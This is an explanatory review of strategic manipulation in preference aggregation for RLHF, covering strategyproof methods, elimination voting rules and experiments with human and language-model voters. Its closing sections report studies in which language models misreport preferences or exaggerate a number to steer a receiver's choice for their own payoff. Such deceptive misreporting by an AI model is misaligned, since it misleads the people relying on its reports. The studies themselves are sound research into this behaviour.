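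Under every strategyproof method, the other raters' reports determine a rater's menu of possible impacts, and the method gives her the one she likes best according to her own report. Her report can't change the menu, so she has no reason to misstate what she likes.

One way to make honest reporting each rater's best strategy is to vote on each query separately. The method uses a rater's reported weights only to determine which of the two responses she prefers, and ignores how strongly she prefers it. The votes can be combined by simple majority or by any other rule under which an extra vote for a response never makes it less likely to be chosen and a unanimous vote always wins. On each query, an honest vote then serves a rater at least as well as any other vote. Her welfare is the sum of what she gets from each query, and one honest report casts an honest vote on all of them, so no other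 report can do better.

Random dictatorship belongs to the same family. The developer assigns each rater a fixed probability, draws one rater and gives the model that rater's ideal behaviour. A rater's report matters only if she is drawn, and then honesty gets her the model she wants. Drawing a new rater for each query gives each rater the same expected welfare as drawing once. Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that the developer doesn't need to train a separate model for each rater, because a single model that answers partly at random can match every rater's expected welfare under the lottery, or come as close to it as the developer likes.

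Under some conditions, even ordinary pooled RLHF belongs to this family. On average, it has the same effect as answering each query by drawing a rater and copying her label. If every rater always picks the response she prefers, nobody gains by lying. This result applies when the model faces pairs like those in training and picks a response from each with the fitted probabilities. The finding that RLHF follows the Borda count, which raters can manipulate by burying a rival, concerns a different use of the fitted reward, in which the developer trains the model to find the highest-scoring response among many. A false label about one pair can then change the winner.

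When raters' labels are noisy, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, pooled RLHF loses this protection. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a rater always gains by overstating the strength of her preferences, and that the more she exaggerates, the more she gains.

### What random dictatorship costs on real preferences

These results don't contradict the 1/k limit. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply to them because each query has only two possible answers and a rater's welfare adds up across queries, which rules out many of the preferences the theorem allows. The 1/k limit is an upper bound on what a strategyproof method can guarantee, and random dictatorship can do worse. If utilities are never negative, choosing the dictator uniformly at random always achieves at least 1/k of the best average, since each rater gets her favourite one time in k. But when welfare is measured relative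 to a coin toss, it can be negative, and random dictatorship may then achieve almost none of the best average.

For example, suppose one rater in ten gives a feature a weight of 9 and the other nine give it a weight of −1. These weights cancel, so the feature doesn't affect average welfare. All ten also care slightly about a second feature and agree on whether they want more or less of it. The best model would decide every query by the second feature, but a randomly chosen rater decides mostly by the first, so most of the shared benefit is lost.

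Wojtowicz and colleagues measured the loss on four sets of real choices. Participants chose between patients for a kidney, recipients of donated food, responses from a language model, or groups of characters in trolley problems. The response data alone cover 2,387 people. For each dataset, the researchers estimated every participant's weights and compared random dictatorship, with equal probabilities, to the model with the highest average welfare:

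| Choices | Welfare lost | Average majority margin | Accuracy on unseen choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney patients | 15.7% | 0.66 | 87.8% |
| Language model responses | 26.0% | 0.60 | 74.5% |
| Food recipients | 31.0% | 0.52 | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 | 60.1% |

The majority margin is the gap between the shares of people on the two sides of a query, averaged over all queries. Random dictatorship loses less welfare when more people agree. All four losses are far smaller than the worst case, but a quarter of the possible welfare is still a lot to give up for honest answers about language model responses.

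The comparison treats the estimated weights as each person's true preferences. This assumption is weakest for the trolley problems, where the estimates predict 60% of unseen choices correctly but score worse than a 50/50 guess on log loss, a standard measure that penalises confident mistakes. Poor estimates can make people look more divided than they are, so the true loss from the guarantee may be smaller. Nobody in the study had a reason to lie, so the figures measure this loss but not how much manipulation the guarantee prevents.

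### Limiting what a group can gain

A developer can also allow some manipulation but limit its effect. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, propose population-proportional alignment, under which a model's answers should reflect the share of raters who rank each response first. Picking a rater at random and giving that rater's first choice (a random dictatorship) would match these shares exactly, but the shares can't be recovered from labels pooled without names, since different groups of raters can produce the same pairwise results.

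The pairwise results do put a ceiling on each response's share of first places. Everyone who ranks a response first votes for it in every comparison, so that share can't exceed the response's lowest share of the vote against any opponent. This ceiling is the response's score under Simpson's rule. Kim and colleagues have the model give each response with a probability proportional to its score, instead of always giving the one with the highest score. In the earlier example with three colours, the scores are 0.6 for blue, 0.4 for red and 0 for green, which equal the colours' shares of first places.

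Compromise candidates do better when raters' favourites are more scattered. In the example with three raters and four candidates, x scores 2/3 and the other three score 1/3 each, so the model gives x 40% of the time and each of the others 20%. If each rater values their favourite at 1, x at 0.9 and the rest at 0, the average utility is 0.56, compared with 1/3 under random dictatorship.

The limit on manipulation concerns a group of raters who share a favourite. Suppose the group makes up a share w of all raters and its favourite has a score of u. The group already supports its favourite in every comparison, so it can't raise u by lying. It can only lower the other candidates' scores, which together must still add up to at least 1 − w, because that is the share of raters who rank one of them first. The probability of the group's favourite can therefore never exceed

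$$\frac{u}{u + 1 - w} \;\leq\; \frac{1 + w}{2}$$

The second figure is a weak limit, since it allows a group of 20% to push its favourite to 60%. The first is often much tighter. If that group's favourite has a score of 0.3, the first limit is about 27%.

A rater may still gain by lying. In the example with three raters, rater 1 truly ranks the candidates y, x, z, w. If she submits y, w, z, x instead, all four candidates have the same score. The probability of y, her favourite, rises from 20% to 25%, which is below the limit of 33%, and the probability of x falls from 40% to 25%. If z and w are worth nothing to her, she gains whenever she values x less than a third as much as y. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their condition differs from strategyproofness. The condition limits how over-represented a group can become but doesn't remove the incentive to lie.

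They tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. When one group manipulated its reports, the probability that its favourite was chosen rose by an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF and 1.2 points under Nash learning. Under a version of their method that leans slightly towards higher-scoring films, the rise was less than 0.1 points. But people preferred the most proportional version's choice to a random film only 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF's choice.

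Kim and colleagues also prove that no method can be both proportional and Condorcet consistent, because a proportional method must give every rater's favourite some chance of being chosen, while a Condorcet consistent one must always choose the Condorcet winner if there is one. Their method has a setting that shifts probability towards the highest-scoring response. At the extreme of this setting, the method becomes Simpson's rule, which chooses the Condorcet winner when raters are honest, but it no longer limits manipulation.

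### Paying raters or changing their weight

Payments can also reward honesty. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes several proposals for such payments, including one by Sun and colleagues from 2024. Many of these proposals build on the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, a standard tool from economics that charges each person for the harm her report does to everyone else.

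For example, suppose rater 1 says response A is worth $5 more to her than B, while raters 2 and 3 say B is worth $2 and $1 more to them. A wins by $5 to $3. Without rater 1, B would have won and the others would have been $3 better off, so she pays $3. If A were really worth only $2 more to her, claiming $5 would get her a $2 benefit for a $3 payment, so she would do better to report $2 honestly.

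The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply here because raters care about their payments as well as the winner. But the mechanism prevents manipulation only by raters who act alone. If raters 2 and 3 each claim that B is worth $10 more, B wins and neither of them pays anything, because either claim alone would have been enough. The mechanism also assumes that raters can put a price on a response, and it gives more influence to those who can afford to pay. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says that financial incentives are often impractical.

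Hao and Duan (2024) reward raters with influence instead of money. In their setting, raters give feedback one after another, and the developer combines it in a weighted average. Over time, the method identifies the most accurate rater and adjusts the weights so that raters gain influence by reporting honestly. This makes sense if the developer can eventually check who was right, but when raters disagree about values, there may be no correct answer. According to *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Hao and Duan assume that raters want to influence only the estimated preferences, not the finished model.

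### Honest ballots or a good winner

One-by-one elimination avoids the loss in average utility that comes with strategyproofness because it doesn't require honest ballots. In the example with three raters and four candidates, random dictatorship never elects the compromise, x. Under weakest-link voting, raters 1 and 3 vote for x from the first round, and it wins. With the utilities above, the average is then 0.9 instead of 1/3.

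The elimination theorems guarantee that strategic raters will elect the Condorcet winner in equilibrium, but not that average utility will be high. The developer also cannot assume that the ballots show raters' true preferences. In this example, a reward model trained on the first-round votes would learn that raters 1 and 3 like x best, although neither does. Labels from a strategyproof method are more useful for training because raters have no reason to falsify them.

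Strategyproof methods also require less knowledge from raters. A rater only has to know her own preferences and trust that the developer applies the method as announced, whereas under one-by-one elimination she must predict how the others will vote.

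## What happens when only some raters are strategic?

The elimination theorems assume that every rater looks ahead, but a real panel probably also includes raters who simply vote for what they like. This mix matters because some rules elect the Condorcet winner when all raters are honest and when all are strategic, but can fail to elect it when the panel contains both.

### Weakest-link voting with a few strategic raters

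Weakest-link voting performs worst when every rater votes honestly. In the earlier example with three raters, rater 1 ranks the candidates y, x, z, w, rater 2 ranks them z, x, y, w, and rater 3 ranks them w, x, z, y. The Condorcet winner x is everyone's second choice, so it gets no votes when all three vote honestly and is eliminated in the first round.

Suppose only rater 1 looks ahead, and she votes for x. Then y has no votes and is eliminated first. In the second round, x, z and w have one vote each, so the tie-break decides which one is eliminated. If it removes x, z beats w in the final. If it removes z or w, x wins by two votes to one.

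Voting for x isn't always her best choice, though. An honest vote would elect her favourite, y, if the tie-break removed z, and would elect z otherwise. If ties are broken at random, she does better by voting for x only if she values x more than the average of her values for y and z.

Rater 1 can't ensure on her own that the Condorcet winner is elected, because she is exactly a third of the group. When J candidates remain, a candidate with more than 1/J of the votes has more than the average number and can't be last. So if more than a third of the raters vote for the Condorcet winner in every round, it reaches the final however the others vote, and the majority elects it there.

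For example, suppose that of eleven raters, three have rater 1's ranking, four have rater 2's and four have rater 3's. If only the first three are strategic, then after y is eliminated, x has three votes while z and w have four each, so x is eliminated and z wins. If the groups instead have four, four and three members, the four strategic raters keep x from being eliminated in either round, and x then beats z by seven votes to four.

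### Elimination by Borda score

When raters are honest, elimination by Borda score doesn't have this problem. *Manipulation of Nanson's and Baldwin's Rules* (Narodytska, Walsh and Xia, 2011) describes two old versions. Baldwin's rule removes the candidate with the lowest Borda score, recalculates the scores and repeats. Nanson's rule removes every candidate with a below-average score in each round. The University of Melbourne, the University of Adelaide and the State of Michigan have used rules of this kind.

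Both rules always elect the Condorcet winner from honest ballots. With n raters and J candidates, each ballot awards J(J − 1)/2 points, so the average score is n(J − 1)/2. A candidate's Borda score is also its total number of votes across all its one-to-one contests. If c is the Condorcet winner and N(c, d) is the number of raters who prefer c to d, then N(c, d) is more than n/2 for every opponent d, and

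$$\text{Borda}(c) = \sum_{d \neq c} N(c,d) \;>\; \frac{n(J-1)}{2}$$

The Condorcet winner is therefore always above average. It is still the Condorcet winner among the remaining candidates, so by the same argument it survives every later round.

If all raters are strategic and rank the candidates afresh each round, the elimination theorem of Bag and colleagues applies, and x wins again. (The theorem doesn't cover Baldwin's and Nanson's own versions, which collect one ranking from each rater.)

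Problems arise when some raters are strategic and others are honest. The earlier example has six raters, two with each of the rankings above. If the two who favour z bury x while the other four vote honestly, x gets the lowest Borda score, 8 points, and is eliminated first. If everyone then ranks the remaining three honestly, w is eliminated next and z beats y by four votes to two.

The four honest raters all prefer x to z and could have prevented this. If they all rank x first, it gets 12 points, above the average of 9. Even one of them could save x in the first round. If a rater who favours y ranks x first, x rises to 9 points and y falls to 8, so y is eliminated instead. But she has then helped to eliminate her own favourite, and x could still lose. If the two manipulators put x last again and the others are honest, x, z and w all tie on 6 points in the next round.

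The same two false ballots also remove x first under elimination by Copeland score. Under elimination by Simpson score, they produce a four-way tie.

Manipulators have fewer options under weakest-link voting because they can withhold votes from x but can't rank it last. A little over a third of the raters can therefore protect x whatever the others do, while elimination by Borda score may require more than half if everyone else ranks x last. A developer who expects mostly honest raters has reason to prefer Borda elimination. Weakest-link voting looks better if a large share of raters will look ahead. Neither is safe if the developer can't tell which to expect.

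### One strategic rater in a pairwise vote

Pairwise voting along an agenda also elects the Condorcet winner at both extremes, but a single strategic rater can upset it. Suppose five raters choose between A and B, and the winner then meets C:

| Number of raters | Ranking, best to worst | How they vote |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | B, A, C | Honestly |
| 2 | A, C, B | Honestly |
| 1 | C, A, B | Strategically |

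When all five raters vote sincerely, A is the Condorcet winner, beating B by three votes to two and C by four to one. But the strategic rater votes for B in the first contest, so B beats A by three to two. C then beats B by three to two. The strategic rater gets her favourite, C, although the other four all prefer A to C. If the two raters who favour B had foreseen that it would lose to C, their last choice, they would have voted for A.

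In these cases the harm comes from strategic raters facing opponents who don't respond. *Welfare effects of strategic voting under scoring rules* (Ianovski, Teplova and Kuka, 2022) reports a similar finding by Chen and Yang about open primaries, in which supporters of one party can vote on the other party's candidate. These outsiders may vote for an extremist their own party can beat. In Chen and Yang's model, welfare was lowest when only the outsiders were strategic. It was highest when everyone was, because the party's own supporters then switched to a more moderate candidate.

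Raters also have to predict correctly how strategic the others are. Ianovski and colleagues describe simulations by Lehtinen in which voters have noisy information about the support for three candidates and assume everyone else votes honestly. Strategic voting lowered Condorcet efficiency, the probability of electing the Condorcet winner when there is one. But it often raised the chance of electing the candidate with the highest total utility, because voters with strong preferences were more willing to vote strategically. In plurality voting, that chance rose from about 35% to as much as 95%.

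In the five-rater example, the mistaken assumption that others vote honestly can make the majority's choice lose. If the two raters who favour B expect honest votes from the rest, they think A will win whatever they do. They therefore have no reason to abandon B, and C wins even though all five raters are now trying to vote strategically.

*A Local-Dominance Theory of Voting Equilibria* (2014) found a similar dip in simulations of plurality voting. Results were better on average than under truthful voting when strategic activity was near its peak, but less of it could make the winner worse. The simulations varied the amount of strategic interaction, which is not quite the same as varying the share of strategic voters.

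### Learning to manipulate with limited information

The strategic raters in these examples know a lot about the other ballots. In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) tested how much a single manipulator can gain with less information. They trained more than 100,000 small neural networks of 26 sizes to vote in groups of 5 to 21, with three to six candidates and everyone else voting honestly.

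Each network received the manipulator's utilities and one kind of information about the group, such as the number of first-place votes for each candidate, the winner of each head-to-head majority contest, or the candidate who would win if everyone voted honestly. The network then chose a ranking to submit. The researchers measured its average gain over an honest ballot, as a share of the utility gap between the manipulator's best and worst candidates, and compared this with the gain of an ideal manipulator who knew every ballot.

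The Borda count was among the easiest rules to manipulate. Even small neural networks could do it successfully when given only the winner of each majority contest. Black's rule, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise, shared some of this weakness.

Instant runoff was quite resistant to networks with limited information, even though the ideal manipulator could exploit it well. Simpson's rule (which the paper calls Minimax) and Split Cycle were the least manipulable of the eight rules across the three ways of generating preferences. Split Cycle discards the narrowest majority in each cycle and elects whoever is then undefeated. When voters and candidates were points on a plane and voters preferred nearby candidates, even the best networks couldn't benefit from manipulating Simpson's rule, Split Cycle or Nanson's rule.

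Whether a voter could gain from manipulation also depended on what kind of information they had. With six candidates, a voter who knew only the first-place totals could manipulate plurality and perhaps, by a small amount, the Borda count, but no other rule. Under the other two preference models, knowing the majority winners was enough to gain against all eight rules, and for most rules the exact margins added little. An organiser who must publish something about the ballots might therefore do less harm by releasing first-place totals than majority results.

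Narodytska and colleagues proved that manipulating Nanson's rule or Baldwin's rule is NP-hard, even for one rater, so no known algorithm can quickly find a winning false ballot in every case as the number of candidates grows. Under the plain Borda count, a single manipulator can find one quickly. But a manipulator doesn't need to solve every case, and Holliday and colleagues found that networks could still learn to profit against Nanson's rule under two of the three preference models.

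A cautious rater may vote honestly even when she expects to gain on average by manipulating. *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026) recounts that some theorists model voters who judge a ballot by its worst possible result, while others ask whether a false ballot does at least as well as an honest one in every situation the voter considers possible. In the five-rater example, B is the rater's last choice, so voting for B fails both tests unless she is sure that C will beat B.

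When one rater gains by voting strategically, the group usually loses, though often only a little. Ianovski and colleagues simulated groups of ten with one manipulator under 15 rules that award points by rank. Welfare usually fell, and it fell most under rules whose largest point gaps are near the bottom of the ballot. The Borda count lost some welfare but still did fairly well. Plurality was one of the few rules under which manipulation consistently raised welfare, but it was still the worst of them.

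### When a whole group can manipulate

Several strategic raters acting together can influence the result much more than one can. In *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, Durand (2026) asks how often some coalition could change its ballots to get a winner that all its members prefer, while everyone else votes honestly.

In his model, each voter has one particular ranking with probability θ and otherwise a completely random one. Every rule he studies has a critical value of θ. In a large group, a coalition can almost always succeed when θ is below that value and almost never when it is above. For plurality with m candidates, the critical value is

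$$\theta_c = \frac{m-2}{3m-2}$$

or 20% with four candidates. The reason is easy to check. At θ = 20%, the leading candidate has the votes of that 20% plus a quarter of the remaining 80%, which makes 40%. Half of the voters with random rankings, also 40% of the total, prefer any given rival to the leader. If θ is any lower, they can elect the rival by all voting for it.

For plurality runoff with four candidates, the critical value is about 6%. For instant runoff it is zero, so any θ above zero makes the rule resistant in a large enough group. Other rules fall into families with equal critical values. Baldwin's and Nanson's rules belong to one family, Simpson's rule to another and Copeland's to a third. Durand tested the model on preference data from Netflix and election data from FairVote, an American group that promotes ranked ballots, and found that it ranked most rules accurately by vulnerability.

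This supports instant runoff as a defence against coalitions, but the model excludes compromise candidates, which instant runoff handles worst. In the model, the top candidate of the favoured ranking is the Condorcet winner and also has the most first places. In the three-rater example, the Condorcet winner has no first places, so instant runoff eliminates it even though every rater votes honestly.

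Rating scales can let a very small group of strategic raters change the result. In an example from *Why Condorcet Consistency is Essential* (2017), 99 voters rate two candidates, and A wins by a landslide if everyone is sincere. If six voters exaggerate their ratings, B wins, whether the rule compares total ratings or uses a version of the median. In a simple majority vote between the same two candidates, those six voters would gain nothing by lying.

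### Raters with coarse beliefs

Raters may have only a rough idea of what others think. *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (Leung, Lui and Pass, 2018) shows that this can make honesty almost optimal in a large group. The paper assumes that a rater believes the others draw their rankings independently from one distribution, whose probabilities are all multiples of a fixed step, such as 5%.

Under plurality, such a rater still has a reason to lie. Suppose she ranks the candidates c, a, b and believes that each of the others is equally likely to rank them a, b, c or b, a, c. Her favourite, c, has no chance of winning, so she gains by voting for a, which might break a tie between a and b. Her expected gain shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of raters n grows.

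Leung and colleagues remove this incentive by adding a margin. Raters submit rankings once. Each round counts first-place votes among the remaining candidates, keeps those within the margin of the leader, and removes the rest. The margin is slightly larger than $\sqrt{n}$, for example about 250 votes with 10,000 raters. Once no more candidates can be removed, the one with the most first-place votes wins.

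In the example, the rule removes c and keeps a and b whatever the rater does, and she has no reason to lie when choosing between those two. More generally, a rater with coarse beliefs expects each candidate either to tie with the leader on average or to be clearly behind. She therefore sees almost no chance of changing which candidates are removed, and the most she can expect to gain by lying becomes exponentially small. A version of instant runoff that removes every candidate close to last place has the same property, but ordinary instant runoff doesn't.

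These rules encourage honest ballots without electing the majority's choice. A compromise that nobody ranks first is eliminated immediately, as x is under honest weakest-link voting. The result also concerns very large groups. Leung and colleagues have in mind more than 10,000 voters, far more than a developer would normally ask about one prompt.

### Mixed groups under repeated elimination

None of this work shows how often one-by-one elimination with fresh ballots elects the Condorcet winner when only some raters are strategic. No theorem appears to give the share of strategic raters needed, and no simulation appears to vary that share under weakest-link voting or repeated Borda elimination. Holliday et al. and Durand study rules that collect one ballot per voter, and in both studies the honest voters never respond to the manipulators.

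The closest result seems to be in *Sequential Elimination Voting Games* (2022), where voters take turns removing a candidate. An appendix extends the paper's description of the outcome to groups that mix strategic and sincere voters. In the cases it enumerates, strategic behaviour has little effect on average welfare but causes large losses for a few sets of preferences. The procedure matters because a voter who removes a candidate alone doesn't face the coordination problem that arises when everyone votes at the same time.

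The one-third condition for weakest-link voting helps only partly here, because it assumes that strategic raters who favour the Condorcet winner recognise it as the winner and keep supporting it. When only some raters are strategic, they must also guess how many of the others are honest, since that determines which option would win if they stopped supporting the Condorcet winner.

### Random labelling errors

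In the six-rater example, random errors do much less damage than burying. If the two raters who favour z rank the candidates at random instead, x gets 11 points on average, y and w get 9 each, and z gets 7. Of the 576 equally likely pairs of ballots from these two raters, only 6 put x alone in last place, and another 22 put it in a tie for last.

In a large group, completely random ballots shrink the gaps between candidates without changing their expected order. This holds for plurality, the Borda count and majority votes between any two candidates. Random flips of pairwise labels have a similar effect. If 60% of raters prefer one response and 10% of labels flip at random, the recorded share falls to 58%. Standard RLHF with balanced comparisons therefore keeps the same expected ranking but understates the differences between responses. If only one rater judges each pair, though, any error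 becomes the recorded result for that pair.

Voting errors are more likely to change the result in small groups, especially in close contests. With nine raters and a 10% chance of error on each vote, errors reverse a majority of five to four about 29% of the time, but a majority of seven to two only about 2% of the time. Copeland's rule is sensitive to these reversals because each one transfers a whole win, however narrow the true majority, while the Borda count changes by only a few points.

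Elimination rules can make new errors in every round and never bring a candidate back. If the Condorcet winner had a 2% chance of being eliminated by mistake in each of nine rounds, it would survive all nine about 83% of the time. Errors also don't stop honest weakest-link voting from eliminating compromise candidates. If a tenth of a large group votes at random among four candidates, a compromise with no honest first-choice support can expect 2.5% of the votes and is still eliminated first.

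Noise and manipulation can also occur together. Ianovski and colleagues simulated voters whose rankings were noisy copies of one correct order, with one manipulator among them. Rules that put their largest point gaps near the top of the ballot were more likely to elect the best candidate, because they were harder to manipulate. For strategic raters under one-by-one elimination, the trembling-hand result covers only vanishingly rare mistakes. Bag and colleagues give no bound for a panel where, say, one vote in ten is a mistake.

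## How strategic are human and AI raters in practice?

In a real vote, nobody can see a rater's true preferences, so a strategic ballot looks the same as an honest one from someone with different preferences. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem by paying participants according to who wins, which determines what each of them should want.

### Four voting rules in the laboratory

In *Strategic, sincere, and heuristic voting under four election rules*, Van der Straeten, Laslier and colleagues (2010) held elections with 734 participants in France and Canada. Most of the 23 groups had 21 members, and six had about 63. Five candidates stood at positions 1, 6, 10, 14 and 19 on a line from 0 to 20. Each participant had a position on the same line and could earn 20 euros or Canadian dollars, minus the distance between that position and the winner's. Participants knew the distribution of positions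 in their group. They voted in four elections in a row under each rule and saw the vote totals after each election.

The candidate in the centre, at 10, was the Condorcet winner. Its success depended heavily on the rule:

| Rule | Elections held | Won by the Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 92 | 45 |
| Plurality runoff | 92 | 51 |
| Approval voting | 24 | 19 |
| Instant runoff | 16 | 0 |

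Under plurality, participants learned to vote strategically. A model of strategic voting correctly predicted 54% of votes in the first election and 87% in the fourth, counting only cases where it made a single prediction. When the honest and strategic votes differed, participants cast the strategic one 78% of the time. This didn't help the Condorcet winner, which won 13 of the 23 first elections and 12 of the 23 fourth ones. Votes concentrated on two of the three middle candidates, and if the centre candidate wasn't one of them, its supporters had little reason to return to it. Theory predicts this coordination failure for one-ballot rules, and it occurred here among people with money at stake.

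Approval voting did better, although it lacks a guarantee too. Voting strategically is easy under this rule, because a voter mainly has to approve every candidate she prefers to the likely winner. The assumption that voters do this predicted 87% of approvals correctly. The centre candidate won the first election in three of the six groups, and the third and fourth elections in all six. So a rule with bad equilibria can still work well in practice, though this evidence comes from six small groups whose preferences lay along a single line.

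Under instant runoff, participants mostly stopped voting strategically. Their rankings agreed with their true preferences on 91% of pairs of candidates, and the centre candidate lost every time. With honest ballots in a group of 21, each of the five candidates gets about four first-place votes. Once the two extreme candidates are eliminated, their votes pass to the two moderates, who then have about eight each. The centre candidate still has three to five, and is eliminated next.

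### Did participants reason backwards?

Plurality runoff was the only one of the four rules with a second round, so it most directly tests whether participants look ahead. In the final, where voting honestly is also the best strategy, 94% of votes were correct. The first round was harder. For example, a participant at position 7 earned 19 euros if the moderate at 6 won, 17 if the centre candidate won and 13 if the moderate at 14 won. The centre candidate would win any final it reached. In a final between the two moderates, each was equally likely to win, so that final was worth 16 euros to her on average. She should therefore have helped the centre candidate reach the final, even though she preferred the moderate at 6.

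Few participants did this. When the honest and strategic votes differed, those in moderate positions voted strategically in only 17 of 91 cases. The stakes were low, since the right final was worth one euro more to the participant at position 7. Participants near the ends of the line voted strategically in 32 of 43 cases, but they only had to abandon a favourite who couldn't win. The best predictor of first-round votes was a simple rule of thumb, which was to pick the candidate one likes most among the three with the best chances.

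Earlier experiments give mixed evidence on how far people look ahead when they vote. Van der Straeten and colleagues cite a 1988 study by Herzberg and Wilson, who varied the length of the agenda in committee votes and found that strategic voting was relatively uncommon. Eckel and Holt (1989) saw more of it when participants repeated the vote and knew one another's preferences, though still less than they had expected. Rietz (2008) surveyed voting experiments and concluded that voters behave largely rationally, but the elections in the survey had three candidates, which makes the reasoning easier.

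None of these experiments tested weakest-link voting. Van der Straeten and colleagues do compare the reasoning required by instant runoff with that required by Bag and colleagues' sequential rules. In both, a strategic voter has to work backwards through every elimination round. If participants had voted as honestly under weakest-link voting as they did under instant runoff, the Condorcet winner would have lost every election there too.

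A little strategic voting might prevent this. With 21 voters and three candidates left, eight votes are enough to keep the centre candidate from being eliminated, however the others vote. Honest voting gives it three to five votes, so it would need another three to five strategic ones. Fresh ballots in each round would also let participants see who had been eliminated before they voted again. No experiment in this literature seems to have tested whether enough of them would use that information.

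### The 2012 Olympic vote

The vote that gave London the 2012 Olympic Games is a rare case of repeated elimination with high stakes and published totals. Bag and colleagues reprint them:

| City | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | 22 | 27 | 39 | 54 |
| Paris | 21 | 25 | 33 | 50 |
| Madrid | 20 | 32 | 31 | – |
| New York | 19 | 16 | – | – |
| Moscow | 15 | – | – | – |
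| Total | 97 | 100 | 103 | 104 |

Madrid fell from 32 votes to 31, and one round earlier New York had lost three votes even though Moscow's exit had freed 15. Neither drop is consistent with a fixed group of honest voters.

Strategic voting could have produced these totals. A member who wanted London to win might have voted for Madrid in round two because she thought it would be easier to beat than Paris, then switched to London in round three. But the same totals could arise if a few members changed their minds, missed a round or voted for New York once as a courtesy. Only four votes need explaining. The number of strategic votes could be zero, or it could be much higher than four, because moves in opposite directions cancel out in the totals.

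### Language models as voters

In *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) designed a direct test of whether language models misreport their preferences when they could gain by it. The test uses 600 small elections under plurality, the Borda count, approval voting, instant runoff and Copeland's rule. Each election has five voters and three to five candidates. The model is given its true ranking, the other four ballots and the tie-breaking order, and then submits a ballot.

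For each election, a program tries every ballot the model could submit, at most 120 rankings or 32 sets of approvals, and works out who would win. The election is manipulable if any of these ballots elects a candidate the model prefers to the winner under its honest ballot. Half of the 600 elections are manipulable by design, so the test can distinguish a model that finds a useful lie from one that lies for no benefit.

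The paper reports baselines but no results for language models. A voter who picks a ballot at random gains in 22% of the manipulable elections, and the rate varies from 13% under the Borda count to 30% under instant runoff. A model that succeeded a quarter of the time would therefore barely beat chance. The test also leaves out rules that collect new ballots each round, so even a full set of results wouldn't show whether models look ahead from one round to the next. Small neural networks can learn to manipulate elections when trained to do it, but a general-purpose language model has had no such training.

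Other experiments have recorded how language models vote, though in simpler settings. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had one model, Qwen3-Next-80B, play three representatives, each told to get the best payoff for its own group. One representative proposed a plan and all three voted on it. A single no vote gave every group a fallback payoff. Over 120 votes, the representatives approved all 37 plans that helped everyone. Each of the other 83 plans would have cost one group points, and that group's representative vetoed it.

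These votes show self-interest but not strategic voting, because honesty is the best strategy in a final yes-or-no vote. Ali had also chosen a model that passed a screening test on such votes, and showed each voter its own payoffs. The proposer's task was harder because it had to foresee that a group would veto a plan that harmed it. When reminded only that the plan needed three yes votes, the proposer chose a plan that helped everyone in 6 of 60 games, compared with about 30 if it had picked at random. When it also saw how many groups would gain from each plan, it did so in 31. Like the people in the runoff experiment, the model voted well in the last step but did badly in the step before.

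Complexity seems to matter for models in other tasks too. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), language-model agents submitted preferences, and a rule matched them with partners. Under the Boston mechanism, which gives priority to first choices, agents who misreported their preferences got partners they liked better. Under a more complicated rule, misreporting often left them worse off, even when some misreport would have helped them.

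A rule that makes honesty the best strategy doesn't guarantee honest reports. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) tested two models in a strategyproof bidding procedure. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid matched its true value of 90 in all 30 trials. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B's did so only once, with bids between 75 and 100. Its bids were off by less than one point on average, which looks more like error than strategy. Llama 4 Scout's honesty score was lower at first because the researchers' software had extracted the wrong number from its answers. A developer who collects ballots as free text could easily make the same mistake.

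The closest thing to one-by-one elimination among language models is in *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025), in which four models debate and vote out the worst contributor each round. The models vote against the contributor they want removed, whereas raters in weakest-link voting vote for the candidate they want to keep. Claude Opus 4 was usually eliminated first and Grok 4 second, leaving o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This order roughly matched the models' ranking on a public leaderboard, so the votes may have followed quality more than tactics. But the experiment didn't assign the models preferences, so it cannot rule out tactical voting.

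Strategic elimination also requires raters to predict one another's later votes, which could be difficult when the raters are language models. In *NomicLaw* (2025), models that proposed and voted on legal rules switched their votes in 58% of rounds on average.

### Ability and inclination

A model may be able to act strategically and still not do it. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) separated ability from behavior in a study of eight models and 39,569 calls. The model was given a number between 0 and 1 and sent a message about it to a receiver, who then chose a number. The receiver's goal was to match the true number, but the model's payoff was highest if the receiver's choice exceeded it by a small amount, at most 0.12.

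The models typically reported the true number plus the amount by which they wanted the receiver to overshoot, and a receiver who knows this habit can subtract that amount. Telling the models to maximise their payoff, or to be honest, made almost no difference. Game theory predicts vaguer messages. If both sides reason strategically, the receiver will distrust an exact figure, so the sender can credibly give only a range. When the model wants a choice 0.12 too high, the most informative equilibrium has two messages, one for numbers below 0.26 and one for numbers above.

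The researchers then told the models how many ranges the equilibrium has. Four reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, stated a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages. The other four models did so in at most 0.5%. None of the reasoning models had used the equilibrium ranges without the hint, and Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that these models can use them but tend not to unless prompted.

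The hint may explain much of this result, though, since the formula for the ranges is standard and probably appears in training data. When the researchers gave an impossible number of ranges, only Gemini 3.5 Flash regularly corrected it, in 9% to 35% of messages. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge a more serious limitation, which is that their receiver was a statistical program that had already learned to correct for exaggeration, so vagueness would have lowered the models' payoffs. The study therefore cannot show what the models would do if being strategic raised their payoffs.

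Voting by a simple average of ratings has no such correction, so the kind of exaggeration that was useless in this experiment can benefit the rater.

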